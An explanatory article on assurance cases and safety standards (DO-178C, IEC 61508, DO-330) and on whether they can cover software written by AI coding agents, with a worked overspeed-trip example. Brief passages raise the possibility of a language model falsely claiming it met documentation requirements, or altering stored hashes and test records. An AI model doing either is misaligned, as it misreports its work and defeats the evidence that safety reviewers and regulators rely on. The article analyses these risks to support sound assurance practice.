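# Assurance cases for code written by AI coding agents

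## Assurance cases, safety standards and coding agents

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. The nuclear, rail, offshore oil and defence industries use assurance cases to show a regulator or another independent reviewer why a system should be trusted before lives depend on it. For software, the property is usually that the program meets its requirements, and the evidence consists of test results, review records, analyses and sometimes mathematical proofs.

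These arguments and the standards behind them date from when people wrote the code. AI coding agents, language models that edit and test software with little supervision, now write much of it. Whether these arguments still work for agent-written code depends on how much they are about the program rather than who wrote the code.

### Where assurance cases came from

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) traces them to the aftermath of the 1957 Windscale accident, and a 1965 law made them compulsory for nuclear plants. Early safety cases were narratives that described the design and gave the reasons for it.

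The idea spread further as the philosophy of regulation changed. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that rules should set goals instead of prescribing methods. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the whole offshore industry, and Rushby reports that the industry's reportable accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the safety cases from that of other changes operators made after the disaster.

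In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design whose emergency shutdown system relied on computers. The engineers preparing the safety case found no good way to fit software into it, so they required an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals. Even then, the argument tended to be hard to follow in prose. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid reported in 1995 that they always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases before they could find the reasoning.

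That frustration led to two notations. The University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation in the early 1990s, and Adelard, a London consultancy, developed Claims, Arguments and Evidence. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) sets out the basic scheme of Adelard's notation, in which an argument links a claim about some property of the system to the evidence for it. The notations differ mostly in emphasis, with Adelard's giving more room to the written justification of each step and York's to the overall structure of the argument.

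### The parts of the argument

An infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, makes a convenient example, and the US Food and Drug Administration does in fact require safety cases for such pumps. Suppose the argument has three boxes, one under another:

- The pump's software never delivers more than the prescribed dose.
- The limiting routine stops the motor once the delivered volume reaches the prescribed volume.
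- Report of the tests on the limiting routine.

In Goal Structuring Notation, each of the upper two boxes is a goal, drawn as a rectangle, and the test report is a solution, drawn as a circle. Arrows with solid heads run from each goal to whatever supports it. Outside the notation, most people call a goal a claim and a solution an item of evidence, and those words are less confusing.

The three boxes leave out the warrant, which is the reason why the good behaviour of one routine is enough to support a claim about all of the software. The notation shows the warrant in a parallelogram, called a strategy, between the two claims. Here it might read, "Argument by showing that one routine controls every command to the motor."

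The remaining elements pin down what the argument means, and SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines each of them:

- A context supplies a definition or a limit. Here it might state that the prescribed dose is the volume a clinician has entered and confirmed.
- An assumption is a statement that the author leaves unsupported on purpose, such as "the flow sensor reads correctly". It applies to everything beneath the point where it attaches.
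- A justification explains why the author included a claim or chose a strategy, for instance because the hazard analysis ranks overdose as the pump's most dangerous failure. It applies only to the box it touches.

SCSC itself points out that drawing the diagram does not make the argument true. A reviewer has to look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a warrant or an item of evidence. For example, a cleaning routine might also command the motor, which would make the warrant fail, or nobody may have tested a dose that the clinician changed halfway through, which would make the evidence weaker than it appears. Some doubt will always remain, because nobody can test every path through software of even moderate size. The argument can make its top claim very likely, but it cannot make it certain except where a proof is available. The UK defence definition of a safety case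 requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reasonably leaves those adjectives out, because a safety case can be bad and still be a safety case.

Holloway and Graydon also rely on a division that researchers in Virginia and York proposed in 2011. The main argument contains the direct reasons to believe that the software does what it should, and the confidence argument contains the reasons to trust the evidence. For the pump, the main argument contains the test results. The confidence argument would cover whether the testers worked independently of the programmers, whether they tested the version that is in the pump, and whether their equipment measured volume correctly. Much of what is assumed about the people who wrote the code ends up in the confidence argument, often without anyone planning it.

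### What DO-178C and IEC 61508 require

DO-178C is the main guidance document for software on aircraft. RTCA, a US advisory body, developed it with its European counterpart EUROCAE, which publishes it as ED-12C. The first edition dates from 1982 and the current one from 2011.

DO-178C sorts software into five levels by the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft. Level A is for software whose failure could prevent continued safe flight and landing, and Level E is for software with no effect on safety. Levels A to D carry objectives, each of which states a result, for example that the high-level requirements comply with the requirements for the whole system. The document also describes activities for meeting each objective, but a developer may propose others. For some objectives, someone independent of the developers must do the checking. Lower levels have fewer objectives.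 The 1992 edition had 66 for Level A, 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D, and the current edition raised the Level A figure to 71.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the result in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency does so in Europe. They certify an aircraft or its equipment, with the software as one part of it. Rushby points out that the US airworthiness regulations never mention software. A rule about systems in general, less than a page long, requires catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable. A separate FAA circular recognises DO-178C as an acceptable way to satisfy that rule for software. The manufacturer proposes how it will comply, and the FAA reviews the work at several stages of development.

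IEC 61508 is a general standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, such as the controller that shuts a valve when the pressure in a chemical plant climbs too high. Its safety integrity levels (SILs) run from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest, and each applies to a particular safety function. Each level limits how often the function may fail dangerously. A function that is rarely called on must fail on fewer than one demand in 10 at SIL 1, and fewer than one in 10,000 at SIL 4. For a function that works continuously, the limits are 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour at SIL 1 and 10⁻⁸ at SIL 4.

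Nobody can run a program long enough to demonstrate a failure rate like 10⁻⁸ per hour, so the software part of IEC 61508 lists development and testing techniques for each SIL, with stronger recommendations at higher SILs. IEC 61508 has no equivalent of the FAA. It requires a functional safety assessment by people independent of the developers, and the required independence increases with the SIL, up to a separate organisation at SIL 4. Many suppliers pay a certification company to do the assessment, and the plant's regulator then decides how much weight to give the certificate.

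Neither standard requires an assurance case in the sense above, though people often speak as if both did. DO-178C mainly lists objectives and IEC 61508 mainly lists techniques and documents, and neither obliges a developer to explain why completing the list makes the software good enough. DO-178C does mention an assurance case as one way to defend an alternative method. The committees presumably had reasons for what they listed, as Rushby remarks, but the standards mostly omit them. Bishop and Bloomfield, writing when IEC 61508 was still called IEC 1508, treated its functional safety assessment and the "accomplishment summary" of the older DO-178B as equivalent to a safety case. That fairly describes their purpose, but an accomplishment summary shows that the developer met the objectives and contains no argument that the objectives were the right ones.

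Other regimes do require the argument itself. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) cite the UK's Defence Standard 00-55 and ISO 26262, the standard for electronics and software in road vehicles. UL 4600, a US standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, is organised entirely around a safety case. Requiring an argument matters a good deal when an AI agent writes the code, because some step in the reasoning may depend on a competent human author. A reviewer can notice that dependence in a written argument, whereas a checklist can be complete even though the reason behind one of its items is no longer true.

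### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is a language model working in a loop with ordinary software tools. A person describes a task in words, and a surrounding program, often called a scaffold, passes the description to the model with a list of available tools. The model replies with a request, such as to open a file, search the repository, change some lines or run the tests. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model responds with another request. If a test fails, the error message becomes part of the input, and the next edit is usually an attempt to fix the error. The loop ends when the model reports that the task is done, or when it runs out of time or budget. Unless someone has built in an outside check, the model's own output determines when the task counts as done.

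Agents can now keep this up through fairly long jobs. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measures agents by their "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in human expert time, that an agent is expected to complete with a given reliability. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. Newer models have since overtaken Opus 4.6, and METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as rising fast and getting harder to measure.

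These time horizons need careful interpretation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of the tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that benchmark-based estimates of task length at 80% success were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure for real work and 41 times longer than Google's.

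Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) also cites a survey by the software company Sonar, whose respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. There is no measured figure for the whole industry, and none of these numbers is specific to flight controls or reactor protection.

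METR's 50% success rate can't be compared directly with the 10⁻⁸ figure for SIL 4, because it measures how often an agent completes a task, while a SIL concerns how often a safety function fails in service. An agent that fails half its attempts could still produce a flawless program in one of the others, but it is difficult to identify which program is flawless.

### Fixed code and an author that is not fixed

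A coding agent produces a set of files. A developer can freeze them, record a cryptographic hash, test them, analyse them and have people read them. Whatever is established about the files stays true as long as they don't change, regardless of who or what wrote them. The code may be wrong, but its faults will also stay the same, which gives testers and analysts a fair chance of finding them.

The agent is not stable in this way. A language model normally picks each next piece of text by sampling from a range of likely ones, so two runs on the same task can diverge within a few lines. METR's procedure allows for this variation by running each model around eight times on every task and then estimating a probability of success, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Rephrasing the request may also lead to a different program. Suppliers also keep replacing the model. According to Cotra,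 Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the estimated time horizon rose from about five hours to about 12. The newer model is an improvement, but a record compiled with the earlier one describes a different agent.

A developer could make an agent's output more repeatable by fixing the model version, turning off random sampling and using a standard form of request. The agent would still differ from a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, because engineers can check a compiler's output against the definition of the language. No comparable specification exists for what an agent should write when given a requirement it has never seen. Tool qualification, the procedure by which a developer shows that a tool is reliable enough to use without fully checking its output, was developed with tools like compilers in mind.

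Human programmers are inconsistent too. They have bad days and misread requirements, and no authority has ever tested one exhaustively. Assurance cases have dealt with this by including evidence about people and how they work. Bishop and Bloomfield list "staff skills and experience" among the grounds for a qualitative argument, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* classes staff competence and the process followed as qualitative or indirect evidence. Trust in the author is therefore already a recognised, if weak, part of an assurance case. That trust rests on people's training and careers, and on long experience of the mistakes programmers make, so a developer using an agent has to find new grounds for it or replace it with evidence about the code.

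In the pump example, the test report on the limiting routine and the analysis showing that no other routine commands the motor provide facts about the code. The assumptions that the programmer understood what clinicians mean by a dose, and would have spoken up if the requirement looked odd, are beliefs about the programmer.

Certifying a product that contains a neural network, such as a car that uses one to recognise pedestrians, is a separate problem. The network makes decisions in service, so engineers have to argue about its behaviour on inputs that nobody can list in advance. When an agent writes the pump's software, the model stays with the developer and the pump contains only conventional code. Ladkin (2025) distinguishes the two problems in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. He reports that none of the people he knew who were working on the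 next edition of IEC 61508 could see how a deep neural network might satisfy the standard's software requirements, and that many of them were drafting a separate document, ISO/IEC 22440, on how to enclose such networks within critical systems. Safety cases for AI models themselves, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examine in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, differ from both because their top claim is that the model is acceptably safe to deploy.

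Ladkin was nearly as discouraging about conventional code written by a language model. Asked whether it could satisfy any of these standards, he wrote in July 2025 that "the quick answer is 'no'". As far as he knew, none of them made any provision for it, and the software part of IEC 61508 alone has more than 50 documentation requirements, which a model might falsely claim to have met. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but his objection was that nobody would have reason to believe the paperwork, rather than that the code must be bad, and a more fluent agent does not remove that problem. How serious it is depends on what each document contributes to the case for the software, which is mostly not stated in the standards.

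## The argument inside DO-178C and IEC 61508

In 2012 the FAA and NASA's Langley Research Center agreed that NASA would try to write out the argument that DO-178C leaves unstated. Holloway and Graydon did the work under three rules: use the standard's own words wherever possible, avoid guessing, and finish the whole argument before judging any of it. MITRE, a US research organisation, had earlier drawn the chapters of the previous edition as boxes under the claim that the developer had taken the standard's considerations into account. That claim could be true even if the software did not work. Holloway and Graydon looked for the reasoning behind the chapters and asked several outsiders, including the FAA's former chief scientist for software, to check the result against the standard.

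### The main argument

At Level D, the least strict level with any objectives, the top claim is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. A separate document describes the intended function, and the airworthiness regulations define acceptable safety. Two claims support the top one:

- The high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements.
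- The executable object code satisfies the high-level requirements.

The engineers who design the aircraft's systems provide the system requirements, and software developers expand these into high-level requirements detailed enough to design and test against. Executable object code is the machine instructions that the aircraft's computer runs. The argument needs both claims because a program can satisfy its high-level requirements and still fail in its function if those requirements misstate what the system needs.

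The warrant is that correct software is safe, which is false in general because a program can correctly implement a dangerous requirement. Holloway and Graydon make it hold by assuming that a separate safety process, outside DO-178C, has already put everything needed for safety into the system requirements. DO-178C supports that process in one respect, by requiring developers to report any derived requirement (behaviour that does not trace directly to a higher requirement) to the safety engineers, who check whether it creates a hazard.

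Each of the two supporting claims has its own subclaims. The high-level requirements must be accurate, consistent, compliant with the system requirements and traceable to them. The object code must comply with the high-level requirements and be robust, meaning that it copes with abnormal inputs. It must also be compatible with the computer it will run on. Any partitions between programs sharing that computer must hold, and any configuration data file must be correct and complete. The evidence for the claims about the object code is mainly test procedures, test results and records that link tests to requirements.

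Neither the programmer nor the source code appears in this main argument, so all of its claims could stand unchanged if an agent had written the program.

### The confidence argument

The programmer's influence enters through the confidence argument. Its top claim is that the evidence is adequate to justify confidence that the software is correct, to the extent its level requires. Five processes support this claim at Level D:

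- **Planning.** The developer defines the activities in advance, in separate plans for certification, development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance.
- **Verification of verification.** Someone checks the tests themselves, which at Level D means checking that they cover the high-level requirements.
- **Configuration management.** The developer labels every version, records problems, controls changes and archives what was released.
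- **Quality assurance.** People with the authority to object confirm that the developers followed the plans.
- **Certification liaison.** The developer agrees the approach with the certification authority and shows it the results. The three objectives here are the same at every level.

Configuration management requires the developer to label each version so that a reviewer can tell which one a test result describes. The developer must also control the tools, because a different compiler version might turn the same source code into slightly different machine instructions. These reasons apply equally to human programmers and agents.

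Quality assurance is harder to transfer to coding agents. An auditor can confirm that a team held the reviews it planned and can ask its members what they did. An agent can also follow a plan, but its log is weaker evidence of care than the same log from an engineer, who is accountable for the work and can explain a decision months later.

### What Levels C, B and A add

Level C adds claims that the high-level requirements are verifiable and conform to the project's standards, and that any algorithms in them are accurate. It also adds a lower tier of requirements, detailed enough to code from, and claims about the software's architecture and source code. The developer must show that the tests executed every statement in the program.

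Holloway and Graydon first put the low-level requirements and source code in the main argument, then moved both to the confidence argument with the agreement of several DO-178C experts. If tests already show that the object code satisfies the high-level requirements, a sound chain of intermediate documents is a further reason to believe that it does. This placement helps a developer who uses an agent because it makes the design documents supporting evidence. But tests never cover every input, and the less a reviewer trusts them, the more the argument depends on those documents, which the agent that wrote the code may also have written.

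Level B adds three claims about compatibility with the target computer and three about whether people can verify the requirements, the architecture and the code. Tests must also make every decision in the program come out both true and false. Someone other than the developer must now check twelve of the objectives that already applied at Level C, including the one that tests execute every statement.

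Developers of Level A software, whose failure could bring down an aircraft, argue for the same properties as developers at Level B but must give stronger reasons for believing the software has them. All the objectives that Level A adds concern this confidence. They include more independent checking and a stricter measure of test coverage, in which tests must show that each condition within a decision affects the outcome by itself. The reasons for confidence also tend to contain the assumptions about the author, so replacing a human author with an AI agent has its greatest effect at Level A.

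### Warrants without reasons

Holloway and Graydon had ruled out guesswork, so they often had nothing to write in the warrant. For the claim about high-level requirements, the warrant is only that compliance, accuracy, consistency and traceability are enough at Level D. Neither DO-178C nor its companion volume of explanations explains why they should be enough. The committee that wrote the standard had tried to write a full rationale. Its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they agreed much less about why, and even less about why an objective should start to apply at one level rather than another.

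This causes no trouble as long as everybody works in the usual way. But one committee member might have wanted low-level requirements because writing them makes programmers notice their own mistakes, while another wanted them because they give reviewers something to compare with the code. If an agent generates the requirements and the code together, the first reason may no longer apply, but the second still does. A developer reading the standard cannot tell how much of the objective's value has been lost.

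The missing warrants are one of six observations that Holloway and Graydon made about the finished argument. Two of the others concern what lies outside it:

- **DO-178C relies on a separate safety process.** That process supplies the link from correctness to safety and also assigns the software level. If it assigns Level D to software that can cause a catastrophe, the developer can meet every objective and still check far too little. Holloway and Graydon doubt that the two processes can stay separate as software takes over more functions.
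- **DO-178C relies on the system requirements.** A developer who follows it will implement a bad requirement correctly. People in aviation understand this well, but DO-178C alone would be a poor guide in fields where software developers write their own requirements. A developer who asks an agent in one sentence to "add an overspeed trip" has moved into such a field, because the agent will have to invent the details.

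Holloway and Graydon also observed that the whole argument depends on the integrity of the plans, results and other records at its base, which DO-178C calls data items. These are supposed to be unambiguous, complete, verifiable, consistent, modifiable and traceable. The standard has no objective that requires showing directly that the requirements are complete or modifiable, so Holloway and Graydon had to treat the whole list as an assumption. They suspect that assessors differ in how much proof they demand, which would explain why some approvals take much more effort than others. Falsified evidence would also undermine the argument through an assumption like this.

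They thought the argument's structure looked adequate in the abstract, but that nobody could judge its lower parts without the records of an actual project. They therefore saw some wisdom in the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of a specific product. By the same reasoning, a regulator could not sensibly approve "code from this agent" as a category. They also thought it feasible to replace the list of objectives with an approach that works directly from an assurance case. At the time, the FAA was drafting a short set of "overarching properties" for this purpose, as an optional alternative to DO-178C.

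### Rushby's reading of section 6.3.1

Rushby supplied reasons for one passage of DO-178C, Section 6.3.1, which lists seven objectives for reviewing high-level requirements. He takes their purpose to be showing that these requirements correctly represent the system requirements. This means showing that everything in the system requirements appears correctly in the high-level requirements, which the compliance objective supports, and that the high-level requirements contain nothing else, which the traceability objective supports.

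The other five objectives are that the requirements are accurate and consistent, verifiable, compatible with the target computer and in line with standards, and that the algorithms are accurate. Rushby first treats these as reasons for confidence in the finding of compliance, since a reviewer cannot reliably compare two documents if one of them is ambiguous. He then tries grouping the five under a single claim that the requirements are fit for purpose, which can either stand beside compliance and traceability or support the evidence for compliance. He has no strong view about which version is closest to what the committee meant. The choice matters because a failure to conform to standards defeats the argument if conformity is part of the claim, but only weakens it if conformity is just a reason for confidence.

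Writing the argument out also exposed a flaw in the text. The title of the traceability objective refers to tracing high-level requirements back to the system requirements, which would reveal any extra requirements. The explanation below it describes tracing down from the system requirements, which reveals only omissions. A team that followed the explanation could miss a feature nobody had asked for.

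Rushby illustrates compatibility with the target computer with an example from the Space Shuttle. Engineers planned a better method for choosing which small thrusters to fire and took its requirements from their simulation code, which had three nested loops. Many months into the review, they discovered that the Shuttle's old computers could not run such loops in the few milliseconds available.

*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (Zrelli, Misson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the section 6.3.1 objectives. It describes how a team developed collision-avoidance software for a drone to Level B. The team translated the high-level requirements into Alloy, a language whose tool searches for counterexamples. The tool found a case in which the software detected a threat but made no manoeuvre to avoid it. One requirement did not state when a manoeuvre should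 begin, and another did not cover several threats at once. The team rewrote both and added two derived requirements, after which the tool found no counterexample. It had searched only cases with up to five objects of each kind, so the result was good evidence but not a proof.

In their review checklist, the reviewer answered "true" to whether the algorithms were accurate, and commented that the item did not apply because the requirements defined no algorithms. This did no harm here, but in a written argument somebody would have had to delete the claim or explain it, so a later reader would not mistake it for a finding.

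### Whether the historical record covers a new author

Because so few of the reasons behind DO-178C are written down, the best evidence for it is its safety record. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious aircraft incident to faulty software, though they had traced some to faulty requirements, which DO-178C does not cover. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, fit the same pattern, because the software acted as specified on false readings from a single sensor. Rushby also admits that nobody really knows why current practice works so well, and that it is unclear how relevant the record is once developers adopt new methods.

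Suppose programmers leave an average of *n* dangerous faults in a program before checking begins, and the checks miss a fraction *m* of them. The program then enters service with an average of *n* × *m* dangerous faults. This average is 0.02 if programmers leave twenty faults and the checks miss one in a thousand, or if they leave two and the checks miss one in a hundred. The flight record cannot distinguish these cases because it shows only that the average is small. It is therefore unclear whether the average would stay small with a new author, who may leave a different number of faults.

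If an agent that leaves 20 faults replaces the programmers, nothing changes in the first situation, but in the second the aircraft fly with 0.2 faults per program, ten times as many as before. This assumes that the checks catch the agent's faults as often as they caught people's. They may not, because reviewers and test designers look for the kinds of mistake they have seen before. An agent might instead leave fewer faults than people do, and then the record would understate how safe its code is. We can't tell from the record which is true.

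DO-178C's objectives were meant to be independent of technology, and aviation has already accepted code that no person typed, which is a reason to be less worried. Zrelli and colleagues, for example, used a commercial generator to turn their design models into source code. But such a generator applies fixed rules to a model that engineers have drawn and checked, so it is much more like a compiler than like an agent. The committee that updated the standard also did not assume that the old objectives would cover new techniques, and wrote separate supplements for model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods.

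The record is therefore good evidence that carefully applied objectives have kept human programmers' faults out of aircraft. For code written by AI agents, it is weak evidence about any objective that works by improving what the author does, and the missing warrants make it hard to tell which objectives those are.

### How IEC 61508-3 reaches a similar claim

IEC 61508 focuses more on how developers work. Its software part, IEC 61508-3, applies to any software that forms part of a safety-related system or that developers use to build one, according to the scope published by IEC (2010). It divides the work into phases. Developers first specify the software's safety requirements and plan how to validate them. They then design, code and test the software, integrate it with the hardware, and validate the finished software. Further clauses cover verification and later modifications. The standard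 also requires an independent functional safety assessment.

An annex lists techniques for each phase and grades them by SIL. In the 2010 edition, tracing the system's safety requirements to the software's is "recommended" at SIL 1 and 2 and "highly recommended" at SIL 3 and 4. Omron's *Is it necessary to choose techniques and measures from those recommended* explains that, in the hardware part of the standard, a developer may leave out a highly recommended technique but must give the reason in detail. The label means much the same in the software part.

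Nobody has reconstructed the argument in IEC 61508-3 as thoroughly as Holloway and Graydon did for DO-178C, but its outline is not hard to find:

1. The hazard analysis gives a safety function a SIL.
2. In each phase, the developers use the techniques recommended for that SIL, or justify leaving them out.
3. The software therefore has the matching "systematic capability", a grade from 1 to 4 for how well development has kept out built-in faults.
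4. Faults in the software will therefore not make the function fail more often than the SIL allows.

The weakest step in the argument is the last, from the assurance that a process provides to the integrity that the software needs. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010), a paper from the University of York, describes a "large inductive gap" between the two. No table relates the use of a technique to a number of failures per hour. The paper proposes closing part of the gap with an explicit argument about the product that shows how each item of evidence supports the required integrity.

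*Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, a German collection with a chapter on guidelines for the standard, criticizes it more harshly, calling it "disastrous" that the software part does not require anyone to demonstrate any property of the software. This criticism is too sweeping for the standard as a whole, which does require developers to validate the software against its safety requirements. Still, the collection sensibly proposes writing a rigorous functional specification, checking it for consistency and completeness, and putting the methods and results in the safety case.

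IEC 61508-3 contains some material that could serve as warrants. The contents list of the draft third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), includes an annex on the properties that give software its systematic capability and how to relate them to the techniques. This annex is informative, while the guide to selecting techniques is normative, so a developer must follow the guide but doesn't have to apply the reasoning in the annex.

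Assessment practice also starts from the process. In the 61508 Association's (2023) checklist for assessors, the first item after general conformance is whether the developer has planned procurement, development, verification and modification with a strategy suited to the SIL. The first evidence requested is a software development plan, which an agent could write in about a minute.

The third edition of IEC 61508, on which voting closed on 13 November 2026, may strengthen this reliance on people. IEC (2026) lists more detailed competence requirements among the changes to Part 1, which covers the whole safety lifecycle. Changes to the software part include new requirements for support tools, a separate table for traceability and added requirements on regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change. A coding agent does not fit well under the requirements for either people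 or tools, because it has no training record or professional standing and makes many more decisions than a tool normally does.

Unlike a table of techniques, an explicit assurance case would let a developer state what has replaced the programmer's competence. Prescriptive standards have the advantage that many experts argue over them for years, while a custom-made case may have only a handful of readers. This shortage of independent review is Rushby's largest concern about assurance cases. He recommends turning documents like DO-178C into template arguments, which the whole community would examine and each developer would then adapt. Such a template would suit agent-written code well, because it would show every developer the same places where the argument depends on who wrote the code.

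### An example: an overspeed trip

In this hypothetical example, an electric motor drives a shaft that could break apart if it spins too fast. A controller samples the shaft's speed, and a contactor (a heavy-duty electrically operated switch) connects the motor to its power supply. A coding agent writes the controller's software to meet this requirement: open the contactor within 50 ms when shaft speed exceeds 3,600 rpm in three consecutive samples 10 ms apart. The 50 ms limit is measured from the third sample.

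The program can be very short. It counts consecutive samples above 3,600 rpm, resets the count whenever a sample is not above the limit, and opens the contactor when the count reaches three.

The top claim, C0, is that the released software performs this trip as required, with the confidence that its SIL or software level demands. Six claims support it:

| Claim | Meaning for the overspeed trip | Does it depend on who wrote the code? |
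|---|---|---|
| C1: The tools are fit for use | The compiler and test equipment neither introduce faults nor hide them | Only if the agent itself counts as a tool |
| C2: The requirements are right and the code adds nothing else | The limit, the number of samples and the time are correct, and the program has no other behaviour | Partly: the values do not, but finding additions is easier if the author reports them |
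| C3: The code satisfies the requirements | The contactor opens in time after every qualifying sequence, and after no other | Partly: a proof does not, but tests leave most inputs untried |
| C4: The checks were independent | The reviewers and testers did not repeat the author's mistakes | Yes |
| C5: The process was controlled | Competent authors followed the plan and recorded problems and changes | Yes |
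| C6: The evidence belongs to the released version | The tested program and the installed program are identical | No |

C2 and C3 form the main argument and correspond roughly to the two supporting claims that Holloway and Graydon found in DO-178C. As in their version, the link to safety comes from outside the argument, here from the hazard analysis that produced the figures of 3,600 rpm and 50 ms. C1, C4, C5 and C6 form the confidence argument. Neither standard uses these labels, and IEC 61508 would spread the same material across its phases.

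C1 covers ordinary tools, whose fitness does not depend on who wrote the source code. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed a separate argument for DO-330, the supplement on tool qualification, but it is unclear whether a similar argument could apply to the agent.

For C2, suppose the requirement had not stated when the 50 ms begin. The shaft could pass 3,600 rpm just after a sample, so the third high sample might come almost 30 ms later. If the 50 ms were counted from that third sample, the contactor could open nearly 80 ms after the shaft passed the limit. If the safety engineers had meant 50 ms from the moment the shaft passed the limit, the program and the contactor would have only about 20 ms between them. Nobody can tell from the code which starting point is right, because that depends on how quickly the shaft accelerates. An experienced engineer would probably have asked, but an agent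 may choose an interpretation and carry on. The agent might also add a routine that closes the contactor again once the shaft slows down. A reviewer can find that routine in the code, and the safety engineers would certainly want to know about it.

Testing matters most for C3. A good test feeds in 3,650, 3,650, 3,590 and 3,650 rpm. The contactor should stay closed, but a program that fails to reset its count to zero will open it. Even a program this small can't be tested exhaustively. If the sensor reports whole numbers from 0 to 5,000 rpm, there are about 125 billion possible sequences of three samples, and running them at 30 ms each would take 119 years. Testers run a few dozen because they expect the program to treat 3,700 rpm and 3,701 rpm alike, based on how programmers normally write such code. A reviewer can confirm that expectation by reading a program this short, but testers rely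 on it much more heavily in a program of 50,000 lines.

C4 would fail if the agent misread the 50 ms and wrote the tests from the same misreading, because the program would pass them all. C5 is the vaguest of the six because it includes the author's competence, which neither standard defines for an agent. The developer can at least record the model version, the instructions the agent received and every change it made.

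C6 needs only a comparison of cryptographic hashes, and the result does not depend on who wrote the code, as long as the agent cannot alter the stored hashes or the test records attached to them.

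## Qualifying the agent as a development tool

Claim C1 in the overspeed example, that the tools are fit for use, might cover the coding agent as well as the compiler and the test equipment. Developers do not have to check a qualified tool's output in full, so if C1 held for the agent, C3 (the code satisfies the requirements) would largely follow, and much of the review and testing of the source code would become unnecessary.

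### When a tool needs qualification

Under section 12.2 of DO-178C, a tool needs qualification only if it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires, and if the developer relies on its output without verifying it as the standard would otherwise require. A program that drafts low-level requirements automates a required process, but it needs no qualification if engineers review the draft as thoroughly as they would a colleague's. Qualification aims to provide confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the process the tool replaces, in the wording that Holloway and Graydon quote.

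Three criteria then sort tools by the harm they could do:

- Criterion 1 applies when the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so that the tool could insert an error. A code generator is the usual example.
- Criterion 2 applies when the tool automates some verification, could miss an error, and the developer also uses its output to justify dropping a different process. An example is a static analyser whose report of "no division by zero" persuades the developer to leave out a run-time check.
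- Criterion 3 applies when the tool could miss an error but the developer drops nothing else because of it. A program that measures test coverage normally belongs here.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), from 1, the strictest, to 5:

| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
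| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

These values appear in the FAA circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), in which the agency accepts section 12.2 and its companion document, DO-330, as a way to qualify tools.

An agent that writes Level A software would need TQL-1 if nobody verified its output. The same agent would need only TQL-5 if all it did was check human-written code for mistakes. Agents usually do both within one task. That makes them multi-function tools under DO-330, which calls for evidence that any mechanisms protecting one function from another work. In an agent, one model writes the code, chooses the tests and interprets the results, so there is no such mechanism to examine.

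### What DO-330 demands

DO-330 contains its own objectives, activities and records. According to AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215 Tool Qualification Document*, DO-330 is independent of any industry, and each industry's standard must define when a tool needs qualification and to which level.

Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument in DO-330 as they had for DO-178C. Its top claim is that the tool performs its intended function with enough confidence for its TQL. The support comes from the tool operational requirements, a document that describes what the tool must do for the people who use it. Even at TQL-5, the developer must show that:

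- these requirements are correct and sufficiently detailed;
- the tool is correctly installed in the place where developers will use it;
- the installed tool's functions and outputs comply with the requirements and meet the needs of the software project.

A confidence argument supports this evidence. The developer must identify every version of the tool, use only authorised releases on the airborne software, and have independent reviewers confirm that the team followed its plans. Someone must also check whether any of the tool's known problems undermines the operational requirements.

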